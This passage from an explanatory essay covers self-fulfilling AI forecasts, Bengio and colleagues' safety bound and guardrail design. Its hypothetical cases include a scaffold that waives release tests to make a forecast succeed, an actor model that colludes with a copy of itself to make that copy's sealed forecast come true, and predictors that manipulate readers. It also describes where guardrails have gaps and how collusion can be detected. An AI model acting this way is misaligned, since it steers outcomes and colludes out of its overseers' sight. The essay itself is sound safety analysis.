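In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 25% and 75% makes itself true. A forecaster that wanted to bring the number to 10 could forecast a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number was below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it was above. The symmetry rules this out, because a forecaster that says 75% at −5 must say 25% at +5, whereas steering towards 10 requires 75% at both. But a forecaster that always pushes the number towards 0 satisfies the symmetry, because 0 is its own mirror image. How much protection the symmetry gives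 therefore depends on the event, and Bengio and colleagues add that it is difficult to check from a system's answers alone.

### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it, even with their safeguards, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Their main theorem states that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

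R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of possible predictors with the same training loss. C is the most that training can multiply that share. With invented numbers, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The inequality follows from simple algebra, so the case for safety depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, which few predictors would give by accident. They argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal favouring such predictors. An inner optimiser of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described might still arise, but it would have to keep making coordinated errors that training penalises.

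These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. The paper lists requirements for the data but gives no finished method for producing that data. It also assumes that the records contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers.

The argument covers harms that a single mistaken forecast is unlikely to cause. But a single forecast is enough for much of the steering that concerns a forecaster's principal. One published number can start a bank run, and one gloomy forecast can lead a manager to postpone a launch.

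### A disinterested predictor inside an agent

Some program has to decide what to ask the predictor and what to do with the answers. Bengio and colleagues call this program the scaffold. In the bank example, the predictor would calculate the chance of a run for every forecast the newspaper might publish, and the scaffold would choose among the fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to use explicit criteria that people can audit. If the criterion were to prefer the safest forecast, the scaffold would publish 10%. This forecast would still influence depositors, but people could read the reason for the choice in the code.

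If no fixed point exists, the scaffold can publish the forecast with the smallest error. In the Covid example, using whole percentages, that is 51%, which would be 26 points too high, while 50% would be 30 points too low. The scaffold can also withhold the forecast.

The main objection is that a program can use an honest predictor with no goals to steer outcomes. Suppose a scaffold that runs a release queries the predictor for the probability that the release ships under two plans. The predictor truthfully gives 50% if the scaffold runs every test and 95% if it waives them. If the scaffold is written to choose the plan with the lowest expected Brier loss, it waives the tests, so the combined system steers the release.

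Bengio and colleagues accept that a system may be agentic even if its predictor is not, and their guarantee does not cover agents built around the predictor. Their safeguard is a *guardrail*, which uses the predictor to estimate how much a proposed step would raise the odds of a specified harm and blocks the step if the increase is too large. Suppose waiving the tests raises the chance of a serious security hole from 1% to 5%. The odds rise about fivefold, so a guardrail that allows at most a doubling would block the waiver.

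*AI Safety* (2026) gives the predictor a similar supervisory role, using the example of an agent that proposes deploying a software patch. The paper treats the predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

The guardrail covers only the harms its designers specify. If waiving a test creates no security risk but makes the release easier to predict, a guardrail against security holes will allow the waiver. The manager could add departures from her written default to the list of harms. She still couldn't directly check the risk estimates for steps the guardrail blocked, because nobody would see what those steps would have done.

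### Links that remain

A forecaster and an actor can have a lot in common even if no message or reward passes between them. Many companies would run both on the same model. An actor that is a copy of the forecaster may be able to guess a sealed forecast by considering what it would have predicted. If it also cares how its copy scores, it has a reason to make that forecast come true. The copies may also share preferences from their training, such as a wish to please the manager. Using models from different developers weakens these links, but the second model may forecast less well.

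The manager can look for such a link with another random draw. Each week, after collecting the forecast, she draws lots to decide whether it will count towards the forecaster's score, and tells only the actor the result. The forecaster has already reported, so if forecasts turn out more accurate in the weeks that count, the actor is probably helping. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence that there is no link, because an actor that recognises the test may behave the same way every week.

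Separate forecasters can also influence events through one another. Suppose two newspapers each publish an AI forecast of a bank run, and depositors react to the average of the two as they did to the single forecast. Each newspaper asks its AI how likely a run would be if nobody read that AI's forecast. If each AI expects the other to publish 90%, each will correctly answer 90%, because the other forecast alone would bring the chance to 90%. Together the forecasts raise the chance of a run from 20% to 90%, even though each AI ignores its own influence. To learn the 20% figure, the newspapers would have to ask how likely a run would be if nobody read any AI forecast. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of several interacting predictors to future work.

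Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) raise a related concern in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. A model asked to predict a future document may predict one that another AI would write. If that AI would write it to manipulate readers, an accurate prediction could also manipulate whoever reads it, even though the predicting model had no such aim.

People can also reveal a forecast to those who were not supposed to see it. If the events team cancels its venue on Tuesday, the developers can guess that the forecast was poor. The manager may tell customers that the release is 95% certain and then, on Thursday, press the actor to waive a test to avoid disappointing them. The forecaster then gets a good score for a release that its forecast helped cause. The manager can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand who will see the forecast, and by making sure that the people who control the release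 are not judged on whether the forecast comes true.
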